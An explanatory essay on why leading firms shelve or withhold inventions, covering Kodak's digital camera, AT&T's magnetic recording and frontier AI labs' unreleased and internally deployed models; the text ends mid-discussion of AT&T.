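# Dominant firms that shelved inventions: Kodak, Bell Labs, Xerox PARC and lessons for AI labs

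## What does it mean for a leading firm to shelve an invention?

A firm shelves an invention when it stops developing something that already works, or chooses not to sell it, even though it could continue. Large companies with strong research laboratories have done this many times, and in some of the best-known cases other firms built the market. Historians and economists have asked whether a leading firm can keep its best technology off the market for long, in studies of cameras, telephones and computers. The question is now a practical one for companies that build artificial intelligence (AI), some of which have systems stronger than any they sell.

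Three American cases dominate the discussion, and most people know simplified versions of them. In the popular version of the Kodak story, which Business Insider's *This man invented the digital camera in 1975* follows, the film company invented the digital camera and hid it to protect its film sales. Bell Labs, the research arm of American Telephone and Telegraph (AT&T), which ran a telephone monopoly until 1984, supposedly built a magnetic-tape answering machine in the 1930s, which AT&T suppressed for fear that people would stop using the telephone. Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center (PARC) supposedly kept a personal computer with a mouse and windows hidden until Steve Jobs of Apple saw it in 1979 and copied it.

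The Kodak and Xerox stories are inaccurate. Kodak began selling a digital camera in 1991, according to Snopes, which rates the Kodak story a mixture of true and false. About 2,000 visitors saw PARC's computer in 1975 alone, according to Stanford's *The Xerox PARC Visit*, which calls the Apple legend wrong in almost every way. The Bell Labs story is better supported. The historian Mark Clark found company memoranda that record AT&T's fear for its telephone business, according to Communications of the ACM.

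### Invention, innovation and three ways of holding back

Scholars of technology distinguish invention from innovation. Fagerberg's guide to the research, *Innovation* (2003), defines invention as the first occurrence of an idea for a new product or process, and innovation as its first commercialization. A firm can only shelve an invention that someone has made to work, so the useful distinction for judging firms is between a working invention and an innovation that people buy and use.

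Decades can pass between an invention and its commercial sale. Fagerberg attributes this gap to the different demands of inventing and selling. An inventor may work anywhere, such as in a university, but a firm that wants to sell the result normally needs production skills and plants, knowledge of the market, a distribution system and enough money. The product may also depend on other inventions that don't exist yet. Leonardo da Vinci reportedly had quite advanced ideas for an airplane, but he lacked adequate materials and, above all, a power source, which came only with the internal combustion engine. A long delay in bringing an invention to market therefore doesn't prove anything about a firm's motives.

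Suppose a bakery develops a loaf that stays fresh for ten days. The owner is shelving it if she files the recipe away and goes on selling ordinary bread, although her ovens could turn out the new loaf tomorrow. She is withholding it if she bakes it for her family and a few favored customers but never puts it on the counter. Withholding means denying the public a finished product that the firm keeps, uses or shows to a chosen few. She is under-commercializing it if she sells it only on Tuesdays, at three times the usual price and without a sign. Under-commercializing means trying to sell an invention, but with too little effort, too late or in the wrong form.

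These labels fit particular inventions better than whole firms, because a single laboratory can have inventions in all of these states at once. According to the Computer History Museum's *Xerox PARC*, many of PARC's ideas never became successful products, but others brought Xerox billions of dollars in sales.

Legal writers often call shelving "suppression." Saunders and Levine (2004), in *Better, Faster, Cheaper*, use that word for the shelving of an invention that others would like to make or use if they knew about it, with the implication that it is at least as good as anything already in use. But people usually disagree about whether the invention was any good, and Saunders and Levine say they did not try to evaluate the superiority or marketability of the technologies in their own cases. "Shelving" is the safer word because it doesn't imply a judgment of the invention's quality.

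### Why a firm might hold back

Since the Supreme Court's 1908 ruling in *Continental Paper Bag v. Eastern Paper Bag*, American patent owners have generally been free to leave their patents unused, whatever the motive. Because the law does not require a firm to explain why it shelved an invention, historians have to infer the motive from memoranda, testimony and conduct. At least five motives are possible.

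One reason a firm might shelve an invention is cannibalization, the loss of sales of its existing product to its own new one. Saunders and Levine give the example of Amgen, which held the major patents on erythropoietin, or EPO, an expensive drug that helps anemic patients make red blood cells. Gisella Clemons, a scientist at the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, found a protein that kept EPO in the body instead of letting it pass straight into the urine, so that patients would need less of it. The laboratory offered the invention to drug companies, including Amgen. According to Martha Luehrmann, who handled the laboratory's licensing, Amgen was not interested because smaller doses would shrink a lucrative market. This evidence is fairly weak, since Luehrmann was speaking unofficially and worked for the laboratory whose offer Amgen rejected. The case also differs a little from shelving,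 because Amgen turned down someone else's invention rather than its own.

A firm may instead see no way to earn money from the invention. Buyers may not want it yet, or the firm may lack the factory or sales force to make and sell it. From outside this looks much like cannibalization, because the invention stays in the laboratory in both cases, but only a firm protecting its old income has turned down a business it saw in the invention.

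Managers may also expect a market for an invention but doubt that the invention is ready for it. Weeds (1999), in *Sleeping Patents and Compulsory Licensing*, shows that when a firm faces both economic and technological uncertainty, leaving a patent unused can be its best forward-looking choice, even if it has no wish to block anyone. Like a financial option, the patent lets the firm wait and decide whether to invest once it knows more.

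A company that shelves a product for fear of harm or scandal may believe that the product would hurt people, or that it would hurt the company by revealing something about what it already sells. The "safer" cigarette of the American tobacco firm Liggett & Myers is an example of the second motive. In the 1960s Liggett's researchers believed that they had identified the cancer-causing constituents of smoke and a way to remove them, and by 1979 the company was describing the work internally as a success. It never sold the cigarette, called XA. Saunders and Levine say this was because a safer cigarette would imply that the others were unsafe, and because the larger firm Philip Morris had threatened reprisals. Their account is one side's version, since it rests largely on a complaint that the city of San Francisco filed against the industry and on the recollections in it of James Mold, Liggett's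 assistant research director. If this account is right, Liggett kept a less dangerous product from smokers to protect itself, and it would be a mistake to call that caution about safety.

The remaining motive is secrecy. Rivals can buy a product, take it apart and learn from it. A firm that uses an invention only on its own premises gives them much less to study.

A firm may have several motives for shelving an invention, and it does not always state the real one. One test is to ask what would have to change before the firm would sell. Fear of cannibalizing an old product should fade once that product is dying or a rival starts selling the new one. Better components should fix a product that was not ready, and a working safeguard should relieve a sincere fear of harm. If the obstacle a firm names disappears and it still does not sell the product, it probably had another reason.

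Ordinary commercial uncertainty is probably the most common reason that firms leave inventions unused. *Win, lose or draw?* (Walsh, Lee and Jung, 2016) reports a survey of American inventors about patents that their employers had filed in the United States, Europe and Japan, which tend to cover more valuable inventions. Four to seven years after the application, 45 percent of the patents were not in commercial use. Inventors could choose more than one reason. Of those who gave any, 48 percent said that the firm was still exploring the commercial possibilities, about 30 percent that the technology or the market had changed, and about 35 percent that the patent served to block other firms. Only 3 percent of all the patents were unused purely to keep rivals out. However, inventors may not know why managers decided as they did, and the reasons tallied did not include protecting the firm's own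 sales from its own new product.

### AI models that the public cannot use

A frontier model is one of the most generally capable AI models of its time. It can write, program and reason across many subjects, and is expensive to train. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, develop frontier models and sell access to them.

Anthropic and OpenAI also have models that they do not sell. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, published in November 2026, Mills drew on more than two dozen unnamed sources to report that these models are far more powerful than the public ones and that the companies have struggled to make them safe enough to release. According to her sources, people inside both companies are debating whether to reserve future frontier models for in-house use, and even whether to train new ones. Outsiders can hardly check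 how large the gap in capability is. An Anthropic spokesperson told her that the company "may slow down or hold back even when it costs us", and added that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

Danger is one reason AI labs have unreleased models, and another is that testing takes time. OpenAI reported spending six months on safety research, risk assessment and further development before releasing GPT-4 (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026, *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*). Anthropic had Mythos Preview, a model with advanced abilities relevant to cyberattacks, available internally for at least six weeks before announcing it, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues.

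Cost and copying are also reasons to withhold a model. One of the AI researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed expected labs to keep their largest models back because selling them would be uneconomical and would invite distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs so that it acquires some of that model's abilities. The researcher expected labs to distill the large models themselves and sell the cheaper ones that result. Of the 20 interviewees who clearly addressed the point, half expected labs to keep models capable of AI research internal, and only a fifth expected public release. Twenty opinions are a small basis for a forecast, but they do show that researchers in the field find withholding quite plausible.

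Most of the older motives for shelving an invention also appear in the AI cases: unreadiness, poor earnings, secrecy and fear of harm. Cannibalization, the motive at the center of the Kodak legend, hardly figures in them. AI differs in how useful a withheld model can be to its owner. Anthropic reported that its staff became on average four times as productive with Mythos Preview. Although that is the company's own figure, even a much smaller gain would be more than a firm gets from an invention it leaves unused. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes in-house use as "upstream" of public products, because a developer that uses its best systems for AI research is shaping what it will be able to release later, and when.

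Two terms therefore need separating. An unreleased model is one that nobody, or almost nobody, outside its developer can use. Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model for its own work, whether or not the public can use the same model. Some papers, including *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), apply "internal deployment" only to systems available exclusively to their developer. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) objects that this leaves out models that do sensitive work inside a lab while customers also use them. It instead counts a model as internally deployed if it carries out "privileged tasks", such as AI research, generating training data, evaluating other models or maintaining the developer's core systems. It discusses unreleased models separately, partly because outsiders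 find it especially hard to judge how capable those models are, and so how much damage a thief could do with them.

A model's status can change. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) lists Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 among the models that their developers appear to have used internally before the public could. During that period the models were unreleased but internally deployed, and the internal deployment may have continued after release. A model can also be in restricted release, a halfway state in which only selected organizations have access. A model in restricted release is withheld, and so is an unreleased model that its developer uses every day. A model is shelved only if it is finished and sits unused in storage.

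### Four questions for every case

Nobody has found a formula that predicts which inventions a firm will shelve. Saunders and Levine identified forty documented instances and studied twenty closely to build a predictive model, but abandoned it because the outcomes depended on dozens of factors, from sunk costs to the incompetence of patent owners. They had expected firms to suppress radical inventions more often, but found that firms had suppressed every type. Suppression did seem more common in markets with few competitors, though they lacked the data to be sure. That leaves comparing cases one by one, asking the same questions of each.

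Evidence that a firm saw an invention's value has to date from the time, because hindsight makes the value of something like a digital camera obvious. That evidence includes what managers wrote, what they paid for and what they patented. A patent alone is weak evidence. Among the patents in the survey by Walsh and colleagues whose inventors recalled a strong commercial aim, about 40 percent had still not been used commercially.

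A firm shelved an invention only if it could have sold it. Whether it could have depends on Fagerberg's list of requirements, the price, and the firm's own line of business. Jobs claimed that Xerox could have become as big as IBM, Microsoft and Xerox combined. Boyd, an engineer at the University of Houston, replies that this was possible but unlikely, since Xerox's business was reproducing documents.

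A leading firm that shelves an invention may be able to stop rivals from selling it for a while if it holds a patent. It may also be able to stop them if it controls something they need. AT&T, for example, forbade customers to use other companies' equipment on its telephone network, according to Smithsonian Magazine. Sometimes a rival puts pressure on the firm that has the invention, as when Philip Morris reportedly threatened Liggett's president. If nobody can stop rivals, the leader's decision determines only who sells the product first.

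The lag is the time between a leader having a capability and a rival having a comparable one. It is hard to measure because first versions are usually crude. Fagerberg cites a warning by the engineer Stephen Kline and the economist Nathan Rosenberg against treating an innovation as a well-defined thing that enters the economy on a precise date. A fifteen-year lag between two laboratory prototypes is different from one between two products that people wanted to buy. With AI models, even the starting date may be hidden. The public learns what a released model can do at about the time of its release, but Stix and colleagues note that it is unclear whether developers assess their internal systems in the same way. Charnock and colleagues add that outsiders without access can hardly verify what a developer reports about those systems. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, got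 such access from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for a May 2026 report, the first to assess the risks of internal deployment across several companies.

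## Did Kodak suppress the digital camera?

The story that Eastman Kodak hid its 1975 digital camera to protect film sales is partly true. Kodak's managers worried about film, and at least one hoped the new technology would fail. But the camera was far too crude to sell, and Kodak spent heavily on digital imaging for the next three decades. It led the American digital camera market in 2004 and 2005 but struggled to make money from the cameras.

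### Sasson's camera

Steve Sasson, an electrical engineer, joined Kodak in 1973, straight from a master's program. Kodak employed mainly chemical and mechanical engineers, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Digital Photography*. Sasson's supervisor let him choose between modeling exposure control for movie cameras and finding out whether a new kind of chip was useful. He chose the chip, a charge-coupled device (CCD), which turns light into electrical signals. Bell Labs had developed the technology in 1969, and Fairchild Semiconductor made the one Sasson used.

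Sasson built the camera largely from parts he found or bought, which Marsh lists in *How the Digital Camera Transformed Our Concept of History*. A lens from a Kodak movie camera projected an image onto the CCD, a grid of 100 by 100 light-sensitive points, or pixels. The exposure took a twentieth of a second. A converter then gave each pixel a four-bit number, enough for 16 shades from black to white. A dozen memory chips held the numbers while a cassette recorder copied them to tape, which took 23 seconds. To see the picture, Sasson moved the tape to a separate playback unit, which took another 30 seconds to display it on a television screen, according to Business Insider. Marsh writes that the camera was as big as a toaster, weighed 3.6 kilograms and needed 16 AA batteries.

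On 12 December 1975 Sasson photographed Joy Marshall, a technician who worked down the hall. Her dark hair and the white background came out well, but her face was static. Marshall looked at the screen, said "Needs work" and left. Sasson had reversed the order of the four bits that encoded each pixel, which left black (all zeros) and white (all ones) unchanged but made most grays wrong. He fixed the fault in about an hour by swapping some wires.

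In 1976 Sasson showed the camera to groups of Kodak managers. He told PetaPixel, for *How Steve Sasson Invented the Digital Camera*, that he would photograph the people in the room before saying anything, then play the tape. They asked why anybody would want to take pictures this way when there was nothing wrong with ordinary photography, and how long it would take to become practical, but not how it worked.

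To estimate when digital cameras could match film, Sasson asked Kodak's research laboratories how many pixels would equal the quality of 110 film, a small cartridge format and the poorest that consumers used. Researchers there told him one million, or two million for color. His camera had 10,000, so he needed 200 times as many for color. He applied Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at a regular interval. If one doubling takes two years, a 200-fold increase takes a little over 15 years. Sasson told the managers 15 to 20 years, and he now calls the forecast lucky.

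Kodak's managers were given a serious case for the digital camera. In his 1976 technical report, Sasson described a small camera that would take color pictures, store them in removable memory and send them over ordinary communication lines. He and his manager, Gareth Lloyd, applied for a patent in May 1977 and received it in December 1978. Kodak did not try to turn the prototype into a product.

### Why Kodak did not sell it

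Kodak's managers raised three objections to the camera, according to *The Problem of Sustaining a Successful Enterprise* (Vinokurova and Kapoor, 2025), a history of the company's decline. They said the pictures had low resolution, the camera would cost too much, and customers probably would not want to look at photographs on a television. Kodak was still making similar arguments in public in 1981, when John Robertson, one of its general managers, said electronic cameras did not suit amateurs because of their cost, convenience, quality and size.

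Kodak's managers had good reasons to object in 1976. The digital camera was the size of a toaster, would have cost far more than a film camera, and had a hundredth of the pixels needed to match Kodak's worst film. Sasson accepts that managers were right to object to the lack of detail. He found it odd that they also objected to viewing pictures on a screen, because Kodak did good business in slides, which people projected onto a wall.

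In his later accounts, Sasson puts more weight on fear. He told PetaPixel that managers saw the camera as "a very scary look at what could be possible in the future", and that nobody at a company that depended on film welcomed a proposal to do without it. But in 2005 he told The Spokesman-Review that his presentations had met with "a lot of curiosity, some annoyance", and that many people had quietly thought digital photography would come, though not soon. At an event described in the National Science and Technology Medals Foundation's *Let Curiosity Drive You*, he also blamed himself for making almost every possible mistake in pitching an idea he did not yet have the data to support.

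The most damaging testimony against Kodak is a line from the New York Times in 2015, which Snopes quotes. It says Sasson learned that Kodak's marketing department could sell the camera but would not, because it would eat into film sales. The line may well refer to a later and better camera than the 1975 one, which nobody could have sold. Snopes inserted the words that identify the camera as Sasson's prototypes, and Sasson worked on digital photography until he retired in 2009. If the line does refer to a later camera, Kodak held back at least one saleable product to protect film, but not the 1975 camera.

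### The film business

Digital photography threatened Kodak because the company made most of its profit on film. Its founder, George Eastman, sold cameras cheaply so that people would buy film for them, a strategy now better known from razors and blades. Between 1888 and 1900 he cut the price of his cheapest camera from $25 to $1, and he estimated that each camera would use at least twenty rolls. Film for the $1 Brownie cost 15 cents a roll, so twenty rolls cost $3. Developing, printing and mounting the pictures cost another 40 cents a roll.

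By 1975 Kodak had 90 percent of film sales and 85 percent of camera sales in the United States, according to a Harvard Business School case study cited by The Nearby Café. Film was also very hard to copy. Willy Shih, a former Kodak executive, writes in *The Real Lessons From Kodak's Decline* (2016) that the factory coated a moving sheet of plastic with as many as 24 layers of chemicals at 300 feet per minute, in the dark. Only Fujifilm and Agfa-Gevaert had the skill and scale to challenge Kodak seriously. Shops liked film because each roll brought a customer in three times, to buy it, to have it developed and to collect the prints.

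The owner of a digital camera pays once and then takes pictures for almost nothing. Even if Kodak had earned as much on each digital camera as on each film camera, it would have lost most of its income. This gave managers an obvious motive to suppress the technology.

### Thirty years of digital products

The most thorough answer comes from an earlier draft by the same two scholars, Vinokurova and Kapoor (2022), *Kodak's Surprisingly Long Journey towards Strategic Renewal*. They interviewed 23 people who had made key decisions at Kodak, including Sasson, Shih and George Fisher, the chief executive from 1993 to 2000. The interviewees had worked there for almost 24 years on average. Because people are likely to remember their own part in a famous failure too favorably, they also read Kodak's annual reports from 1958 to 2006, its filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, executives'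 speeches and internal technical reports.

The draft reports that as early as 1978 Kodak's forecasters expected digital technology to replace film in the 2000s. It cites no document for this, although interviewees had shared forecasting models with the researchers. If this is right, the forecast was remarkably good, since digital cameras first outsold film cameras in 2002.

Kodak also kept working on the technology. In 1972 it assigned 22 researchers to develop electronic image sensors, and they had a working one in 1979. In 1981 Kodak put it into an industrial movie camera that took more than 2,000 pictures a second and cost $110,000. Marsh writes that Kodak withdrew from digital photography after Sasson's prototype and restarted only when Sony showed an electronic camera in 1981. That may be true of Sasson's project, but it is not true of the company.

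Sony's Mavica alarmed the whole industry. It was electronic but not digital, recording pictures on a small floppy disk as an analog signal, like a frame of videotape. The prototype had 279,300 pixels, slightly worse than a television picture, while a frame of 35-millimeter film held the equivalent of about 10 million. Sony took six more years to bring the camera to market, and Canon began selling an electronic camera first. Prices and pixel counts from Vinokurova and Kapoor and from Marsh show how slowly electronic cameras became something an ordinary family might buy.

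| Year | Camera | Pixels | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | Sasson's prototype | 10,000 | Not for sale |
| 1981 | Sony Mavica (prototype) | 279,300 | About $660, Sony's estimate |
| 1986 | Canon RC701 | 380,000 | $2,595 |
| 1987 | Sony Mavica (American launch) | 380,000 | $4,000 |
| 1991 | Kodak DCS | Over 1 million | $20,000 to $25,000 |
| 1994 | Apple QuickTake 100, made by Kodak | 307,200 | Under $1,000 |
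| 1997 | Kodak DC210 | About 1 million | Under $1,000 |

In the early 1980s, 80 percent of the film cameras in use had cost less than $50, and they took pictures as good as those of a digital camera with more than two million pixels. No electronic camera came near that combination of price and quality for well over a decade.

Kodak chose to compete on picture quality, first with professionals. In 1986 it built the first sensor with more than a million pixels, and a subsidiary soon sold factories and scientists a camera that used it. Kodak's 1987 equipment for sending still pictures over telephone lines let CBS News get images out of Tiananmen Square in 1989, when the Chinese government had blocked satellite video. The DCS, a Nikon film camera body fitted with Kodak electronics, was the first digital single-lens reflex camera on the market. Kodak sold only 974 of them between 1991 and 1994,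 mainly because few people could afford a camera that cost more than $20,000.

Kodak offered families a mix of film and digital technology. In 1992 it began selling the Photo CD, which let customers shoot ordinary film and receive high-resolution digital copies on a disc. Kodak also designed and made Apple's QuickTake 100, which sold about 80,000 units in its first year. Vinokurova and Kapoor call this an eightfold increase on all the digital cameras sold until then, which implies an earlier total of about 10,000.

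Kodak then released its own consumer cameras, which reviewers often rated the best available. Worldwide sales of digital cameras first passed one million in 1999. Kodak had the largest share of the American market in 2004 and 2005, and ranked third in the world, behind Canon and Sony, according to a 2005 newspaper report.

Kodak's digital photography business did not break even until 2003, 28 years after the prototype. In 1992 Ty Govatos, a securities analyst, estimated Kodak's operating losses on electronic photography at $200 million to $400 million a year. That is one outsider's estimate, but a company trying to suppress digital photography would probably not have lost money on it for so long.

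### Evidence that Kodak delayed

Some managers nevertheless wanted the change to come late. In the late 1970s Lloyd asked Douglass Harvey, who ran the division where Sasson worked, whether Sasson should continue with the digital camera. Harvey replied, "Yes, and I hope you will fail." This attitude was old at Kodak. C.E.K. Mees, the founding director of its research laboratories, had said he hated to see earlier work on photocopiers because it would help others displace film. But Harvey let the work continue, which a manager determined to suppress the camera would not have done.

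Vinokurova and Kapoor also write in their draft that Kodak tried to postpone the switch to digital in its most profitable markets, amateur photography and movie film, because it had no clear plan for making money afterward. In 1982, a year after the Mavica, Kodak demonstrated a device that displayed film pictures on a television. They suggest that this show of strength may have kept rivals from selling electronic cameras until 1986. The published article gives a simpler explanation for Sony's delay, which is that the pictures were poor, the price was high, and manufacturers were still establishing a standard for the disk. These problems would have held Sony back whatever Kodak demonstrated. The article also omits Harvey's remark and the statement about postponing the switch, so this part of the case rests on the draft alone.

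The products Kodak sold are better evidence. It introduced a new film format, the disc camera, in 1982 and another, the Advanced Photo System, as late as 1996. According to Vinokurova and Kapoor, it hoped that the sharpness of the Photo CD would make customers reject its competitors' low-resolution cameras. In 1987 Kodak launched a range of equipment for electronic still pictures that did not include a camera. It had developed one but never marketed it. This little-known camera is a better example of shelving than Sasson's prototype, because rivals were already selling similar products. Vinokurova and Kapoor do not give Kodak's reason. Kodak may have been protecting its film business, or it may have noticed how badly such cameras sold.

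Kodak under-commercialized some of its digital inventions, probably in part because it feared for its film business. But it also lost heavily by overestimating how quickly digital photography would arrive. Fisher, who came from the electronics company Motorola, told the two scholars that Kodak had expected a fast change and had to find an interim strategy when it didn't happen.

### Why leadership did not pay

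Shih, now a professor at Harvard Business School, argues that Kodak's main problem was the technology itself. Digital cameras depend on semiconductor chips, and making chips has nothing in common with making film. The same kinds of chip go into computers and telephones, so chipmakers could spread their costs over many large markets. Suppliers sold components to anyone, and the parts fitted together like building blocks, so a good engineer could put together a camera without a century of experience.

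Kodak invented important parts of the digital camera, including the color filter that almost every color image sensor now uses. But Shih believes Kodak had little hope of becoming a large supplier of sensors. Sony was better placed because it already made electronics and had entered the sensor business early for its video cameras.

The number of competitors supports him. By the end of 1998, more than 70 firms had entered the digital camera market with over 250 models, according to earlier research that Vinokurova and Kapoor quote. Kodak had only two serious rivals in film. Digital camera prices fell quickly, and the owner of a Kodak digital camera didn't need to buy anything else from Kodak.

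Shih was president of Kodak's consumer digital business from 1997 to 2003, so he is not a neutral witness. He calls the charge that the company compromised its digital work to protect film "overblown", and says his division was free of the old business and won a leading market share. He arrived 22 years after the prototype, so he did not witness the decisions of the 1970s and 1980s.

Sasson, who worked at Kodak for 36 years, disagrees with Shih. He told PetaPixel that the company had a "resistant attitude" to digital photography and that a different approach could have led to a different outcome. But he says Kodak resisted because it could not make nearly as much money from digital photography as from film, which is close to Shih's point. They differ mainly on whether Kodak should have accepted lower profits sooner.

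Lucas and Goh (2009), in *Disruptive technology*, blame Kodak's organization. They build on the work of Clayton Christensen, a business scholar who argued that well-run companies reject some new technologies because their best customers aren't asking for them, and that by the time those customers do ask, it is too late to enter the market. Lucas and Goh add a struggle between employees who use the firm's abilities to bring about change and those whose old skills have become fixed habits. They conclude that middle managers, the company's culture and a rigid bureaucracy prevented Kodak from responding quickly, even though the board kept appointing new chief executives. By then Kodak had lost nearly 80 percent of its workforce.

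Vinokurova and Kapoor reply that Kodak was willing to change its idea of itself. For example, they note that in 1984 the company's official description of its business replaced the word "photographic" with "imaging." This is weak evidence about middle managers, because executives write such descriptions. Vinokurova and Kapoor's interviews may also give a slightly too favorable picture of the company, since the interviewees included managers who had championed digital products, and opponents are less likely to be well represented.

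Shih's account partly supports Lucas and Goh. He recalls internal strife because some managers in the film business felt entitled to jobs in the digital business or wanted to control how Kodak sold digital products. In 2003 Kodak merged the two divisions. Bureaucracy probably slowed Kodak down and cost it money, but it can't explain why digital cameras earned so little even when Kodak was selling more of them in America than any other company.

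### Phones, patents and bankruptcy

Sony and Canon overtook Kodak in cameras, and camera phones then destroyed most of the market for all three companies. The first camera phone went on sale in Japan in 1999, and such phones reached the United States in 2002. Their pictures were poor, but users didn't seem to care, Marsh writes. Apple introduced the iPhone in 2007, and as phone cameras improved, most people no longer needed a separate camera.

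Phones with large, sharp screens let people show and send pictures without printing them, just as Kodak had found what looked like a replacement for film. In 2005 it had appointed Antonio Perez, a former Hewlett-Packard executive, as chief executive, and in 2007 it began selling inkjet printers to consumers. Kodak charged about $50 more than its competitors for the printer and half as much for the ink, hoping to attract people who printed a lot. Ink, like film, would have been a product that customers had to keep buying.

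Kodak made money from its digital patents by requiring other camera makers to license them. Vinokurova and Kapoor describe the licenses as an important source of revenue as film declined, though they give no total. Snopes says that Kodak received substantial sums from the 1978 patent on Sasson's camera. That patent expired in 1995, four years before annual sales of digital cameras reached one million, so most of Kodak's patent income from the boom must have come from later patents.

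The film business was shrinking faster than Kodak could cut its costs. Film factories have high fixed costs, and movie theaters, whose orders for film prints had kept the factories busy, were changing to digital projection. Kodak's inkjet business needed cash while the company was also paying to close its film operations. Kodak filed for bankruptcy protection in January 2012.

### Would an earlier camera have saved Kodak?

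Releasing a digital camera in the late 1970s would not have helped Kodak, because it had nothing worth selling. Sony's experience is the best guide to what would have happened if Kodak had tried in the early 1980s. Sony was an electronics company with no film sales to protect, and its prototype had 28 times as many pixels as Sasson's. Sony still took six years to bring the Mavica to market, and the American price was about six times its first estimate.

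Moving faster from the late 1980s seems unlikely to have protected Kodak from falling prices or the iPhone. The company could have sold the electronic camera it had already developed and put its own name on the QuickTake, which might have won it loyal customers and better terms from shops before competitors arrived. But only about 10,000 digital cameras had sold worldwide before the QuickTake, so Kodak would have been leading a tiny market. It later reached first place in the United States anyway, but this did not bring profits.

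Waiting also let Kodak keep profiting from film, whose sales did not start to decline until 2001, 26 years after Sasson's first picture. Shih argues that leaving film early would have meant giving up billions of dollars in profits with no other products to replace them.

Kodak probably had a better chance of survival outside photography. Fujifilm, its smaller rival, applied its skill in chemistry and coating to other complex materials, and moved into pharmaceuticals and cosmetics. Kodak tried something similar in 1988, when it bought the drug company Sterling for $5.1 billion, but it borrowed heavily for the purchase and sold the business in 1994. Shortly before that sale, it had also parted with Eastman Chemical, a subsidiary that George Eastman had founded to supply his film factories and that went on to become a major industrial company.

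## Why did the Bell System bury magnetic recording but license the transistor?

AT&T stopped developing magnetic recording in the 1930s because its managers feared that Americans would telephone less if they knew that someone might be recording them. In 1952 it offered to license the transistor, a far more valuable invention, to any manufacturer that would pay $25,000. By then the federal government was suing to break up the company, and its managers did not want to draw attention to its power by charging a high price.

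Kodak could not stop other companies from selling digital cameras, but AT&T had much more power over its rivals because it owned the telephone network that their products had to connect to. AT&T, its regional telephone companies, Bell Labs and the manufacturing subsidiary Western Electric made up the Bell System. In 1956 the Bell System controlled 85 percent of local telephone facilities in the United States and 98 percent of long-distance facilities (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, 2017). Western Electric made more than 90 percent of the country's telephone equipment.

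### Hickman's answering machine

Magnetic recording was already more than 30 years old when Bell Labs took it up. Valdemar Poulsen, who worked for the Copenhagen telephone company, built the first magnetic recorder, the telegraphone, in 1898. Current from a microphone passed through an electromagnet, which magnetized some parts of a moving steel wire more strongly than others. Running the wire past the magnet again produced a current that reproduced the sound. The London Daily News thought the telegraphone would be especially convenient for "a man of business", according to Smithsonian magazine's *How the Spread of the Answering Machine Got Put on Hold*.

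The telegraphone sold very badly. *Crossed Wires and Missing Connections* (1995), a history of the machine, puts much of the blame on the management of the American Telegraphone Company, which made it in the United States. Edwin Rood, a watch manufacturer who ran the company from 1909, skipped board meetings that its bylaws required. The company went bankrupt in 1920. It probably sold no more than 170 machines in total, including those a court-appointed receiver sold after the bankruptcy.

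Bell Labs began funding research on magnetic recording in 1930, according to Saunders and Levine's summary of Mark Clark's 1993 article *Suppressing Innovation*. It had already developed the Vitaphone sound system for motion pictures, and outside companies, including the Dictaphone Corporation, were pressing it to produce magnetic recorders.

The engineer Clarence Hickman took on the work. *Clarence Hickman #2* (Brady, 1999) reprints a 1978 letter in which he described it to his great-niece. Bell Labs gave him a telegraphone, whose wire had to move at about six feet per second to make a usable recording. Hickman replaced the wire with tape an eighth of an inch wide and a thousandth of an inch thick, and placed the poles of the magnet opposite each other. This cut the speed to about nine inches per second and gave much better sound. A five-minute recording now needed 225 feet of tape instead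 of 1,800 feet of wire. Hickman was recalling events from more than 40 years earlier and wrongly remembered Poulsen as a Swede, but his account of the engineering is plausible.

The tape was a thin strip of steel that could be erased and reused, which suited telephone messages. Hickman built an answering machine about six feet tall that beeped when nobody picked up the telephone and then recorded the caller. For six months in 1934, callers to Bell Labs heard a recorded greeting and could leave a message. Saunders and Levine add that limited field tests also succeeded.

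Accounts disagree about the year the machine was in Hickman's office. The best-known account, *How Ma Bell Shelved the Future for 60 Years*, an excerpt from law professor Tim Wu's 2010 book *The Master Switch*, gives early 1934, but Wu's later column in Communications of the ACM says early 1935. The earlier date is almost certainly right, since Saunders and Levine take 1934 directly from Clark's article, and Smithsonian magazine, which also draws on Clark's research, gives the same year.

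### The fear of recorded calls

Soon after Hickman demonstrated the machine, AT&T ordered Bell Labs to stop the work. The memoranda that Clark found show why. Managers expected businesspeople to avoid negotiating by telephone if the other side could record the call, and other callers to avoid using it for anything illegal or immoral. One executive wrote that if callers thought there was a reasonable chance of being recorded, "it would greatly restrict the use of the telephone".

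Smithsonian magazine dates that remark to 1930, the year Bell Labs began funding the research and four years before the trial. AT&T therefore had this objection before Hickman had anything to show. He could not have overcome it with better engineering, because a cheaper and clearer recorder would have worried the executives more.

The memoranda reportedly estimated how much business was at risk. Wu writes that Clark quotes a figure of about two-thirds for the share of calls that were obscene, indecent or ethically dubious. The American Telegraphone Company had made a similar accusation earlier, claiming that AT&T feared losing up to a third of its business. Neither number looks like a measurement, and American Telegraphone had reason to blame AT&T because it could not sell its own recorder.

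The fear turned out to be wrong, since people went on using the telephone after recorders became common. But it was less foolish at the time than it sounds now. According to Saunders and Levine, wiretapping was legal and telephone users already worried about their privacy. Still, AT&T seems to have given little weight to the extra calls that answering machines would complete when nobody picked up.

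AT&T also wanted to control what customers connected to its lines, according to Saunders and Levine. More speculatively, they suggest that the company may have wanted to expand into radio, film and television but knew this would attract antitrust lawyers. Clark emphasizes the culture of the Bell System. Its managers believed in universal service, a telephone network that everybody could use, and thought recording would undermine it.

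AT&T's alternative to recording supports the view that it objected to recording in particular. In 1936 it began letting customers forward their calls to a distant switchboard, according to Recording History's *AT&T's Response*. AT&T leased these switchboards to answering services, whose operators wrote down messages by hand. The company evidently knew that people wanted someone to answer their calls when they were out, but it chose an expensive method that left no recording of the caller's voice and also earned money from the lease.

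AT&T shelved magnetic recording for a reason that resembles concern about cannibalization. An answering machine doesn't replace a telephone, but AT&T feared it would make people value the telephone less.

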